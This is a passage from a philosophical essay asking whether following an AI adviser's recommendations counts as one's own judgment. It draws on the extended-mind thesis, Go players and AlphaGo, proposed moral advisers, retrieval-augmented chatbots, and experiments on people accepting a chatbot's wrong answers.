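The brother also gives the adviser more information than Huang gave AlphaGo: the state of the roof, his debts and how soon he wants the money. The adviser decides what to ask, combines the answers and works out what he should do. This is rather like Galaxy Zoo, where people supply the observations and the system manages the process. By Smart's criteria, the case for calling the brother part of the adviser's thinking is stronger than the case for calling the adviser part of his. He is still the principal,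 and the sale is for his benefit, but he can benefit from the reasoning without doing any of it, as a patient benefits from an operation.

One can use the substitution without accepting that machines think. It is a simple way to apply the test from Alexis's case of whether anything she noticed could have changed the outcome. A robot arm could have replaced Huang. A setting that accepts every recommendation could have replaced the brother, but not the sister, who turned down the low offer.

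This test is about what a person would have done, so we can't apply it by counting approvals. A principal might approve a hundred recommendations in a row because she examined each one and found it sound. Her record would look just like the brother's, even though she would have refused a bad recommendation.

### A permanent adviser that talks

A defender of the extended mind could say that Huang is an unfair example. The match was a one-off, he and AlphaGo barely interacted, and AlphaGo's task was to win while his was only to place stones correctly. An AI adviser may differ from AlphaGo in all these ways.

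The length of the match can't be the main problem. Suppose the novice keeps the earbud for twenty years and uses it in every game he plays. AlphaGo is now as constant in his life as the notebook is in Otto's, but we are no more tempted to say that he is good at Go. The defender may rightly reply that Otto would also be lost without his notebook, but Otto uses the address to carry out his own plan. The novice's instructions leave him nothing to work out about the game, even when the earbud works perfectly.

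Perhaps the man who placed AlphaGo's stones would need to talk with it for its reasoning to become part of his own judgment. Smart imagines a walker in the woods who hears an unfamiliar bird and asks a digital companion what it is. The companion runs a program that recognises birdsong and tells him. If a human expert's answer could extend the way the walker forms beliefs, Smart sees no reason why an answer from a constant, trusted and reliable digital companion could not. He also imagines a later version that helps its user remember and create things through an exchange in which each contribution prompts the next.

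Even if we accept this about the walker, after twenty years of asking and thousands of true beliefs about which bird was singing, he may still be unable to tell a robin from a wren. The beliefs are his, but his companion identified the birds. Likewise, the brother believes that he should sell the house, but the adviser worked this out. An argument that his beliefs extend into the adviser does not yet show that the adviser's reasoning is his.

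A richer conversation could change this if the novice uses what he learns. If he asks why a stone belongs in the corner and learns that it protects a weak group, he may spot the next weak group himself and suggest a move, and he has then begun to play. But he could also ask why after every move, enjoy the explanations and go on placing stones as before. Both conversations go back and forth, so both may pass a test that requires only two-way influence, even though nothing he says in the second affects where the stones go.

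The brother and his adviser do share a task, since both are working towards a good decision about the house. But people can share an aim without sharing the work. A client and his accountant both want his tax return to be right, but she may do all the sums.

So the three replies help to explain why Huang wasn't playing Go, but they give little support to an obedient principal whose adviser is always there and ready to talk. The limit that Vold and Chalmers propose would still apply to that adviser, because it works out its recommendations largely by itself. But a defender who accepts this limit gives up a lot, because it excludes advisers that do nearly all the reasoning, and those are the cases where people worry that a principal has stopped judging. The limit still allows advisers whose users contribute a good deal of thought, but most people would already say that those users were judging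 with help.

### Players who learned from the machine

Other Go players used AI to improve their own play. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost five private games to AlphaGo some months before Lee's match. He said the games made him see Go "completely differently", and his world ranking rose sharply, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the choice of another Go program, KataGo, which simulated 10,000 ways the game could continue. The quality of the moves stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to improve after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to introduce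 new moves earlier in their games. On average, new moves contributed less to the quality of play than familiar ones before AlphaGo, and more afterwards.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives stronger evidence than the timing alone that AI caused the improvement. Players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not. The review reports an overall gain of about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining much more than older ones.

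Some of this may be imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, which suggests that players copy the program. Shin and colleagues found that memorising could not fully explain the better decisions.

Even a player who has memorised a program's opening differs from Huang. The moves are in her own memory, and she has to recognise when they apply. Sooner or later her opponent will play a move the sequence doesn't cover, and she will have to find the reply herself.

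## Theodore and the moral adviser he always obeys

Philosophers who propose AI advisers for moral decisions disagree about whether users, like those Go players, should have to find some answers for themselves. In one design the adviser works out what the user ought to do, and in another it mainly asks her questions.

### An adviser that answers and an adviser that asks

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start from small everyday failures. A woman who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but she doesn't know what it is made of or where each bin's contents end up, so she often picks the wrong bin and falls short of her own standard. She would tell their adviser which values and principles matter to her, and the software would gather the facts and tell her which option best fits those values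 and principles.

Many people could not list their principles, so the adviser could instead ask the user what she thinks is right in various circumstances, store her answers and work out rules from them. She could also choose a ready-made version. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine one that Catholic experts have programmed for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know which principles apply in a given case. A panel of moral experts would also choose basic filters for every version, such as a bar on advising anyone to kill or steal.

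Giubilini and Savulescu adapted the adviser from the work of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by how an "ideal observer" would react to them. This imaginary judge knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who gives everybody the same verdict, the adviser gives verdicts that depend on the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that when it tells a user she ought to do something, this means she ought to do it if those are her principles.

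Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves the user too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject each result, without needing to understand how it follows from them. If the adviser stopped working, her decisions might be hardly better than before she had it. They also expect her to question her values less, because people are already reluctant to change their values and will be more so when a reliable machine has based its advice on them.

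They model their own adviser on Socrates, who questioned people about their opinions. The user proposes an answer first and always makes the final decision. In between, the adviser checks whether the facts support her answer, whether she is using a word such as "person" too loosely, and whether her argument contains a fallacy. It might also warn her that she has slept badly, or that her conclusion is far from common sense. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it aimed to increase their capacity to decide reflectively for themselves.

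### The argument about Theodore

Erler and Müller introduce Theodore in *AI as IA* while answering the objection that a moral adviser hands its user the results of moral reasoning "on a plate", so that her own ability to reason wastes away. They first reply that nobody has to do all of his own thinking. Theodore, for example, wants to invest his savings for retirement but has no wish to learn how investing works. He can reasonably leave most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and accept that he will never be much good at investing.

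They don't think this reply works for weighty moral choices. A person who always defers on those, and who can only repeat the adviser's rationale when somebody asks for his reasons, has arguably failed to develop an important part of himself. So they consider a different reply, and give Theodore a moral adviser as well. It is on his phone wherever he goes, it regularly gives him advice, and he always accepts the advice without hesitation. Using the three conditions that Clark kept from Otto's case, one could then argue as follows:

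1. An outside resource is part of a person's mind if it is always there, is easy to use and has his automatic trust.
2. Theodore's adviser meets these conditions.
3. The adviser is therefore part of Theodore's mind.
4. Any reasoning that a part of a person's mind does is that person's own reasoning.
5. So when the adviser reasons about what is right, Theodore is authentically reasoning about what is right.

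Erler and Müller think this reply's main weakness is that it "stands or falls" with the extended-mind thesis, which is controversial. They prefer to answer that many advisers would not replace moral reasoning. A Socratic adviser would make its user reason more, and a device that tracked her progress towards her charitable goals would not interfere with her reasoning. Even when an adviser recommends a solution, the user doesn't have to obey it blindly.

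This is the better answer, but it doesn't help Theodore, who does obey blindly. He also can't combine it with the extended-mind reply, because that argument requires him to accept the advice automatically, and he would stop doing so if he began to weigh it.

Erler and Müller are also too generous to the argument. It fails if the extended-mind thesis is false, but the thesis alone isn't enough to make it succeed. The thesis shows at most that the adviser is part of Theodore's mind. The conclusion that the adviser's reasoning is his own also depends on the fourth step, which someone fully convinced about Otto's notebook could still reject.

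### Thoughts that are in a mind but are not its owner's judgment

Suppose a man clearly remembers locking his front door but can't get rid of the thought that it is open. That thought is part of his mind if anything is, but if we asked him whether the door is open, he would say it is locked. So a compulsive thought can be wholly inside a person's head and still contradict his judgment.

A defender of Theodore will point out that the man rejects this thought, whereas Theodore accepts his adviser's conclusions. Suppose instead that a hypnotist plants in the man's mind the thought that his sister is cheating him, and he wakes up sure of it and never questions it. He now believes it, but the hypnotist chose the belief, and the man didn't work it out from anything his sister did. Gertler's Elsa, whose thoughts a demon controls, is in much the same position. Accepting a thought without hesitation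 may make it a person's belief, but somebody else may still have done the judging.

Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, imagine a chip that steadies its owner's mood by sending small electrical pulses to the brain. Robert, who has bipolar disorder, is considering a stressful job far from his family, friends and therapist. Whenever he starts to feel anxious about the move, the chip calms him, and he ends up indifferent to risks that his anxiety would have helped him weigh. He takes the job, and his health suffers. Taylor, who is recovering from a trauma, temporarily uses the same kind of chip to suppress flashbacks and anxiety so that he can take part in therapy.

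Kiener and Douglas define autonomy as making and carrying out decisions that fit one's own values, beliefs and preferences. They think the chip plausibly reduces Robert's autonomy and increases Taylor's in the long run. The difference depends on how each chip affects its owner's ability to appreciate his situation and act on his reasons, not on location, since both chips are inside the skull. Robert still considered the offer, so we might call the decision his own but impaired. Even so, the case suggests that Theodore would gain nothing by moving his adviser from his phone into his head.

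Many people fear that a device in the brain could take control of its owner. Buller (2025), in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, traces this fear to the belief that intervening directly in the brain threatens a mind in a way that ordinary persuasion does not. Whether or not that belief is right, the fear makes sense only if a device can be in a person's brain without becoming part of her mind.

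Some supporters of extension describe cases in a way that allows for this gap. In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo return to the regular customer Clark and Chalmers mention and suppose he relies on his waitress to determine what he should order. They treat this as a possible case of a mind extending into another person, but also say that he is "offloading his decision-making" to her. If both descriptions can be true, then showing that an adviser is part of a person's mind doesn't show that the person still makes the decision himself.

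One could reply that "mind" must then mean too little, since a person's mind is surely what he judges with. Gertler offers a way to make sense of this. She accepts Clark and Chalmers's wide boundary as valid, but says the real dispute is about which states make up the mind in the sense that defines the self. We might use the wide boundary to predict what Theodore will do, since nobody could predict it without knowing about his adviser. But we would need a further argument to show that we can also use it to learn what Theodore himself thinks is right.

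### When Theodore stops arguing

Suppose Theodore argues with his adviser throughout their first year. He asks for its reasons, disagrees with some of them and changes his mind about others. He then decides it is nearly always right, gets tired of arguing, and accepts everything it recommends from then on. By Clark's conditions, the adviser's moral reasoning clearly becomes Theodore's own only when he stops taking part in it. The same conditions also favoured the credulous driver over the careful one.

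That is hard to believe about moral reasoning in particular. During the first year, Theodore could have explained to a friend why he had refused to lie for her and answered her objections. Later he can only read out what the adviser told him, which is the condition that worried Erler and Müller.

The Socratic adviser leads to an equally odd result. It is designed to leave the moral conclusion to its user, so he has little to endorse automatically. It would therefore hardly qualify as part of his mind, however much it improved his thinking.

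Other researchers call what Theodore does "cognitive surrender". *Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shaw and Nave treat AI as a "System 3" that can supplement or supplant a person's intuition and deliberation, and use this term for the result. Ganapini and colleagues think the theory faces significant problems. Still, Shaw and Nave list AI with a person's own systems of thought and yet say that the person has surrendered something to it.

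### Automatic judgments inside the head

Theodore's best response is that most people's moral judgments are automatic too. When a cashier gives a woman too much change and she hands it back without thinking, nobody says she has surrendered her judgment to her habits. John Danaher argued more generally that if we object to AI assistants because they let people act without thinking, we should object equally to the automatic processes people already live with.

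Bauer and Dubljević (2019), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, argue that much of the automatic processing within a person is good, and even essential to her sense of autonomy, but that the same is not true of automatic processes in a device. She approves of some of her inner routines, and others come from her upbringing or from evolution. They conclude that AI assistants threaten autonomy more as they become more closely integrated into people's thinking. The argument about Theodore implies the opposite, since close integration is supposed to be the reason he has lost nothing.

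The example of the woman with the change supports Bauer and Dubljević's point. Perhaps she once thought about honesty, decided that keeping the money would be stealing, and acted on this so often that it became a habit. Giubilini and Savulescu note that quick moral reactions can grow out of earlier reflection. Her habit saves her from repeating a judgment she has already made, but Theodore's habit is to accept whatever the adviser tells him, even on questions he has never considered.

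But not every inner routine has such a respectable history. Giubilini and Savulescu mention people who sincerely believe in equality but whose racist intuitions often distort their judgments. Suppose such a man is choosing between two job applicants and instantly dislikes one of them because of her race. His adviser reminds him of his commitment to equality and recommends her as the better qualified. Although the dislike arose in his own brain and the recommendation came from his phone, the recommendation fits his values much better, so Bauer and Dubljević's general preference for inner processes is wrong in this case.

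This example supports Theodore's case more than any of Clark's conditions does. It suggests that a conclusion can be a person's own because it follows from values he holds, no matter who or what worked it out.

### A sum and a promise

Coin and Dubljević, whom Erler and Müller cite on the extended mind, defended a similar idea about mathematics in 2021. They imagine a brain implant that does calculations its user's own brain can't. Drawing on Clark and Chalmers, they argue that using the implant gives her authentic mathematical knowledge, and that what she does with it is an authentic achievement. They compare trusting the implant to trusting a cochlear implant. A deaf person who hears a fire siren through a cochlear implant knows there is a siren without having to check the device first.

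The comparison makes it plausible that she knows the answer to the sum. It is less plausible that getting the answer was her achievement, for the same reasons we doubted that the man who placed AlphaGo's stones could take credit for its moves. If Theodore's adviser is reliable, Theodore may likewise know that he ought to keep a certain promise.

Knowing this is still different from having judged it. When someone hears a siren, we don't expect her to give any reason for thinking it's a siren except that she heard it. But if Theodore breaks a promise to his brother, his brother will want to know what Theodore thought was more important than the promise, and "my adviser said so" doesn't tell him. Coin and Dubljević's implant could make a correct answer available to Theodore, but to answer his brother he would need to see for himself what counted in favour of breaking his word.

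### Values that Theodore stated in advance

A defender can make a better case by choosing the right adviser. Suppose Theodore uses the one Giubilini and Savulescu propose. Before he asked it for advice, he thought about his values and told it what they were. Its latest recommendation is new to him, but he has already endorsed the principles from which it follows. The adviser would meet a version of the past endorsement condition, which Edgar's navigation phone did not meet, because Theodore has supplied some of the content himself.

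The defence works well for simple choices. If Theodore has decided to buy only free-range eggs, and his adviser tells him which box on the shelf meets that standard, the moral judgment is his and the adviser supplies a fact. He does not need to think it through again in the shop. An obedient AI agent that ordered the eggs for him would be carrying out his decision.

It works less well for the ready-made versions. A man who picks the Catholic adviser because he doesn't know which principles apply has endorsed a source and let others decide its contents, much as Edgar did. He may have good reasons for trusting the Church, and his decision to follow it may be entirely his own. But he hasn't considered the particular principles the experts put in, and he didn't choose the basic filters that every version contains.

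Even when the principles are Theodore's own, he can endorse them without endorsing everything that follows from them. A student who accepts the axioms of geometry hasn't judged every theorem to be true, since she hasn't heard of most of them. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a similar moral case, in which a man wants to be altruistic in the way utilitarians recommend, by doing as much good as he can without favouring himself. The adviser tells him to give away half his income. He might agree to give only a third, or decide that such a demanding theory can't be right.

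If stating his principle had meant endorsing its consequences, he would now be reversing a judgment about his income. It is more natural to say that he has just discovered what his principle required and is deciding about it for the first time. Giubilini and Savulescu regard this as a strength of their design, because a surprising answer can lead the user to adjust his principles and his particular judgments until they fit together. But the user gets this benefit only if he is willing to resist the answer. Theodore would give away half of his income without hesitation and never find out whether he believed in the principle.

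New facts cause similar trouble. Lara and Deckers describe Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and thinks it is fine to do so. On an island he finds animals that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. As he is about to drop them into boiling water, they speak to him. He formed his principle about mussels without imagining anything like this, so he would be foolish to simply apply it here. Lara and Deckers think a computer would go on treating the animals as mussels, because it can only use features that somebody specified in advance. This argument is weaker now that language models can discuss talking shellfish without any special preparation. But if a better adviser notices that the animals can speak and concludes that Geoff should spare them, it has gone beyond the principle he endorsed.

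### Two values and a dying aunt

The hardest test for this defence is a case where Theodore's stated values conflict. Suppose he has told his adviser that he cares about honesty and about sparing people pain. In answer to its questions, he has also said that he would tell a colleague her report was poor, even though it would spoil her afternoon, but would not tell a widow that her husband used to mock her behind her back.

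Now his aunt is dying in hospital, and she asks him whether her estranged son has asked about her. He hasn't. The truth would hurt her badly, but she might then ring her son herself while she still could. Theodore asks his adviser what to say.

The adviser might measure pain on a scale from 0 to 10 and look for the point above which Theodore would rather deceive someone than hurt her. Suppose it puts the colleague's pain at 2, the widow's at 8 and the aunt's at 5. His earlier answers show only that the point lies between 2 and 8. If the adviser sets it at 4, it will recommend a kind lie to the aunt, and if it sets it at 6, it will recommend the truth. Both settings fit everything Theodore has told it. His past endorsement therefore can't explain why he gets one answer and not the other, which depends on how the adviser chooses a point between 2 and 8.

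A strict ranking would leave no gap. Lara and Deckers describe an earlier proposal by Savulescu and Maslen in which the user ranks his values by importance. If Theodore ranks honesty first and the adviser applies the ranking without exception, he should tell his aunt the truth. But the same ranking would have required him to tell the widow the truth if she had asked, and he has said that he wouldn't. Few people have values that they would put first in every situation, however much it harmed somebody else.

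The defender can fairly reply that nobody's earlier values settle every new conflict. If Theodore thought about his aunt by himself, he would also have to go beyond his earlier decisions, and we would still call the result his judgment. But he would then be weighing her pain against her chance of speaking to her son, and the result would depend on how he saw each. When he obeys the adviser he does no weighing, which is why the defender appealed to his past endorsement. Where that endorsement doesn't settle the conflict, he has contributed nothing to the choice between the two answers.

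Perhaps a very good adviser could predict what Theodore would decide if he thought carefully. Its advice would then suit him better than advice based on an arbitrary number. But a wife who knows that her husband would refuse a bribe hasn't refused it for him. An accurate prediction gives Theodore the answer he would have reached, which may be all he wants when he is choosing eggs, but it doesn't mean that he considered what he owed his aunt.

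The adviser could also ask Theodore questions. Lara and Deckers want their Socratic system to do this when a user's reasons clash, by asking for a further principle that would decide between them. Theodore would then have to think about what honesty is worth to a woman who has a few days left, and whether she would want to be spared. He might ask the adviser how people in her position usually feel, and welcome its help. But since the adviser's questions would give him no recommendation to obey, he would have to reach the answer himself.

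## Assistants built on language models, condition by condition

Theodore's adviser exists only in philosophers' examples, but people now ask similar questions of assistants built on large language models. In a single conversation, such an assistant can recommend a decision, ask a Socratic question and look up a train time. Many also keep notes on their users between conversations. Philosophers disagree about how to describe the relationship between such an assistant and its user.

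### Extenders and useful tools

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced the term "AI extender" in 2019 for an AI system so tightly coupled to a user that it extends her cognition. They define a cognitive extender as a physical or virtual thing outside a person that is coupled to her to enable or improve her thinking, and whose benefit she loses when it is absent. It is an AI extender if AI technology is directly responsible for the ability it gives her. The definition also covers cases where she loses more than that benefit, as she might if her own skill had faded while she used the extender.

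Their example is Helen, who is 80 and has Alzheimer's disease. She used to rely on paper labels around the house. Now she wears glasses that label what she sees, recognise her relatives' faces and guide her when she goes out. If the glasses broke, she would lose all this help and might cope less well than she did with the paper labels.

People lose the benefit of any useful tool when it is absent, so an extender must differ from other tools in being "coupled" to its user. To explain coupling, Vold and Hernández-Orallo use the dimensions of integration proposed by the philosopher Richard Heersmink, including how much information passes between person and tool, how long the connection lasts, how far the person trusts the tool and how closely it is tailored to her. All are matters of degree. They add that relying on an AI extender is in some ways more like relying on another person than on a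 notebook, because the extender can do things that only people could do before, such as recognising a face.

On this account, an assistant meets the conditions by degree. It might score highly on availability and personal fit but poorly on trust. The account also requires some improvement in the user's thinking, so an assistant that made her thinking worse overall would not be an extender, however much she relied on it. The trust-and-glue conditions don't require this improvement, since Twin Otto's mistaken notebook could meet them.

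### Who starts the look-up

A language model also uses outside resources, so one can ask whether the model itself has something like an extended mind. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) tested the idea in *ChatGPT, extended* by building Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy.

They collected 58 of his publications, nearly 980,000 words, and cut them into 7,931 paragraphs and, for comparison, into 1,086 longer sections. Software turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When somebody types a question, an app converts it into numbers in the same way and finds the 20 closest paragraphs or the five closest sections. The app pastes these above the question and sends everything to the language model, which writes the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model's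 training unchanged, so the passages work as a kind of external memory.

When Smart and colleagues asked the plain model who Otto was, it commented on the Germanic origins of the name. Given the passages, it correctly identified him as the man with the notebook. But the plain model also got this right once they told it to answer as Andy Clark, so it must have absorbed some of his work in training. They argue that this overlap does no harm as long as the outside information shapes the answer. Inga could consult a notebook for an address she also remembered, and someone who can multiply in her head can still do a sum on paper.

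A more serious problem is that Digital Andy's language model never looks anything up. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas the app searches Clark's writings and passes the results to the model. Each exchange begins and ends with the app, so it would be just as reasonable to call the model part of the app's extended processing. Smart and colleagues therefore conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, although they note that this is Smart's view and that the three don't all agree. The objection wouldn't apply to newer models that start their own searches.

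Applied to people, this test favours the user over the assistant. The woman decides to ask about her father's house, and the answer comes back to her and affects what she does. But her brother passes too, because he also asks and receives an answer, even though the adviser does nearly all the work in between. Starting the process may make his mind the candidate for extension, but it doesn't show that he judged anything. He might also soon stop starting it, because an assistant that reads his email could recommend accepting an offer before he has thought of asking.

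### Finishing someone else's sentence

Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo think the trust-and-glue conditions miss what is new about generative AI, because those conditions rest on the assumption that only the person produces anything. If a hammer or a notebook feels effortless to use, that is a sign it is doing what its owner wants. But their 2025 paper, *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements during the game. The racket could feel just as effortless while partly steering her, so the feeling would not show that the stroke was hers.

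"Midtended" is a coined word for something between intended and extended. For example, a speaker at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it. The speaker already held the opinion, but the colleague supplied part of the sentence. An AI system could do the same. Midtention occurs when the system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and she keeps some sense of being its author.

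For Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, midtention involves small contributions, such as words the system suggests while someone is writing her own sentence. Most chatbot use doesn't qualify. They call it conversation when someone asks for a letter and receives a whole one. When the woman asks whether to sell and reads a recommendation, she is conversing with her adviser. But suppose she is writing to the estate agent and has got as far as "I would not accept less than". The assistant suggests a figure, and she presses a key to accept it. She now intends to hold out for a minimum price, an intention she didn't have before and that the assistant helped to form.

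Whether that intention is really hers depends on why she pressed the key. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, but also from "trust, laziness or fear that one's own standards are lower". Their definition requires only a sense of authorship, which she could have in all of these cases. For example, she might sincerely say she chose the price even if she only left the suggested one in place.

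People seem to feel less ownership of their work when they hand over more of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. Those who used the language model felt the least ownership, and in the first session 83 per cent of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. The study was small, and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis, so it only weakly supports the distinction between small and large contributions.

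A position paper from May 2026 went further than any of these accounts. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should model AI as part of the self, a working component of a person's attention, reasoning and self-control. They think that safety then depends on how the person and the system regulate each other, and that constraining the system from outside will not achieve it. Their scheme still separates advised from replaced judgment, because people set the goals and make the value judgments while the AI does work such as finding patterns in large amounts of data. They warn against "unstructured delegation", in which the system takes over evaluation as well. Following that warning still requires a way to distinguish a person who judges with an AI system from one who has handed the judging over.

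One of the measures that Gutoreva and colleagues suggest for this kind of coupling fails to do so. It is mutual information, which says how much we learn about a person's decisions from knowing the AI's:

I(D; R) = H(D) − H(D | R)

D stands for her decisions and R for the AI's recommendations. H(D) is our uncertainty about her decisions, and H(D | R) is what remains of it once we know the recommendations. If we know what the adviser told the brother, we know what he did, so no uncertainty remains and the measure is at its maximum. His sister sometimes refuses unpredictably, so she would usually score lower. The other suggested measure is how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's. It separates the siblings but, like a count of approvals, doesn't distinguish obedience from careful agreement.

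### Always there, and sometimes unable to find the note

The trust-and-glue conditions give more definite questions to ask about a phone assistant that saves facts about its user and draws on earlier conversations. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) imagines LLM-Otto, who has told such a chatbot about his favourite places in New York and asks it to remind him of them. Osler thinks LLM-Otto's remembering is highly distributed across him and the chatbot, because he uses it regularly, reaches it easily and trusts it, and it tailors its answers to him and lets him remember what he otherwise couldn't.

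LLM-Otto meets the constancy condition because of his habits, and many people use AI often enough to develop similar ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 31 per cent of American adults said they interact with AI several times a day. But constancy requires that a person rarely act without consulting the resource when it is relevant. In a laboratory experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, people who had a chatbot on the same screen as a set of puzzles consulted it on only slightly more than half of them. The participants had not had years to get used to the chatbot, as Otto had with his notebook, but the result shows that having an assistant within reach is not enough to meet the condition.

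Access is excellent when the user wants something new, since she can ask at almost any hour and read the reply within seconds. Access to what the assistant has stored is less certain. Clark mentions in one of his books that he has a cat called Lolo. When Smart and colleagues asked Digital Andy about the cat, the version that searched paragraphs found the passage, but the version that searched longer sections missed it and did not recognise that Clark had a cat. The sentence about Lolo was in the database both times, but in a long section about other things it had too little effect on the numbers used for the search.

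An assistant's stored notes could fall anywhere between the poorly connected memories of Inga's friend Lucy and memories that only a psychotherapist could bring out. Suppose the woman told her assistant in March that her father's roof leaks, and asks it in June what the house is worth. If the assistant's search misses the note, it will confidently value the house as if the roof were sound. Otto can at least leaf through his notebook when he suspects something is missing, but she may have no reason to suspect it.

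### What the user agreed to

A note the assistant has stored can meet the past-endorsement condition, but a recommendation it has just composed cannot, because nobody had seen the text before. If the woman said in March that she wouldn't need the money for a year, and asked the assistant to remember it, she consciously accepted that information, and the assistant stored it because she did.

An assistant may also store conclusions about its user that she has never endorsed. After she asks a few questions about bills, for example, it might note that she worries about money, and she may not know the note exists. At that point the note is more like another person's remark about her. If she later reads it and keeps it because she thinks it is true, she has endorsed it.

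Even a note that a user wrote herself may not come back to her in the form she accepted. Otto reads the same words he wrote down, but a system like Digital Andy uses the stored text to generate a new answer, which can contain things the text did not. Osler imagines LLM-Otto asking for his favourite places and receiving a list that includes the Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art, which does not exist. LLM-Otto then searches all over Manhattan for it. Osler treats this as a distortion of LLM-Otto's remembering, not just as false information from outside, because the chatbot is so much a part of how he remembers.

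The fourth condition gives a reason to doubt that description. LLM-Otto accepted the other places on the list before the chatbot stored them, but he never accepted the invented museum, so only the other places are comparable to Otto's entries. An assistant that displayed its user's notes word for word would preserve the link to what she had accepted as well as paper does. By storing her note that she doesn't need the money this year, the assistant could then be part of that belief. Its advice to wait until spring, based partly on that note, would still be new to her.

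### Accepting wrong answers

The experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) are the best evidence that people sometimes endorse a chatbot's answers automatically. Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

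In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles. Shaw and Nave assigned 121 of them at random to work alone and gave the other 238 a chatbot, GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

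| | Worked alone | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Advice followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Puzzles solved correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The last row of the table allows a better estimate: access to a wrong chatbot lowered the success rate by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, including those on which people ignored it. If it affected only the puzzles on which they consulted it, the drop on those was 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. So in roughly a quarter of the cases where people consulted a wrong chatbot, they got a puzzle wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

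People with the chatbot did not seem to notice how often it was wrong. They were more confident in their answers than people without it, at 77 per cent against 65, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People were more likely to follow its wrong answers if they said they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test. Shaw and Nave found the same pattern in two further experiments, one with time pressure and the other with payment and feedback, which brought the total to 1,372 people.

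A person who follows a chatbot's wrong answer hasn't necessarily accepted it without thinking, since they could have checked it and made the same mistake. People also overruled wrong answers more often than right ones, so some of them were checking. But the results are hard to explain unless many people did not check. Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender, a term that also fits Theodore's obedience, from using a tool such as a calculator for one step in one's own reasoning. This is close to the distinction between replaced and advised judgment.

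So some users meet Clark's third condition at least some of the time, even with a chatbot they have never used before. Their trust is weak evidence of the chatbot's quality, since in the experiment they trusted it even though it was wrong on half the puzzles. The chatbot might still pass Vold and Hernández-Orallo's test of improving its users' thinking, because people who had it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, averaged over its right and wrong answers, against 46 per cent for those who worked alone.

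### How often an assistant guesses

Testing a chatbot that has hidden instructions to be wrong half the time doesn't show how reliable ordinary assistants are. The trust-and-glue conditions don't show this either, so reliability needs separate evidence. One useful measure is what a model does when it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

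Rates on this test vary widely between models. The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so a high rate does not mean that the model is usually wrong.

Suppose two assistants each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first gives 12 wrong answers, a rate of 60 per cent, and replies "I don't know" to 8. The second gives one wrong answer, a rate of 5 per cent, and replies "I don't know" to 19. Real models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, so a model with a higher rate could still give fewer wrong answers overall.

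A user who believes whatever she reads gets a dozen false beliefs from the first assistant and one from the second, although both could meet the trust-and-glue conditions equally well. A user who checks answers also has good reason to prefer the second assistant, because she learns from its "I don't know" answers which questions she has to research herself.

### Easy to use and hard to see into

Even a very reliable assistant may be opaque, meaning that its user can't tell how or why it produced an answer. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that the same chatbot can be transparent in another sense. An experienced carpenter thinks about the nail, not the hammer, and somebody used to a chatbot likewise stops noticing the text box and thinks about her question. The replies are in plain language, so she understands them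 without effort. But she doesn't know what texts the model learned from or why it gave this answer.

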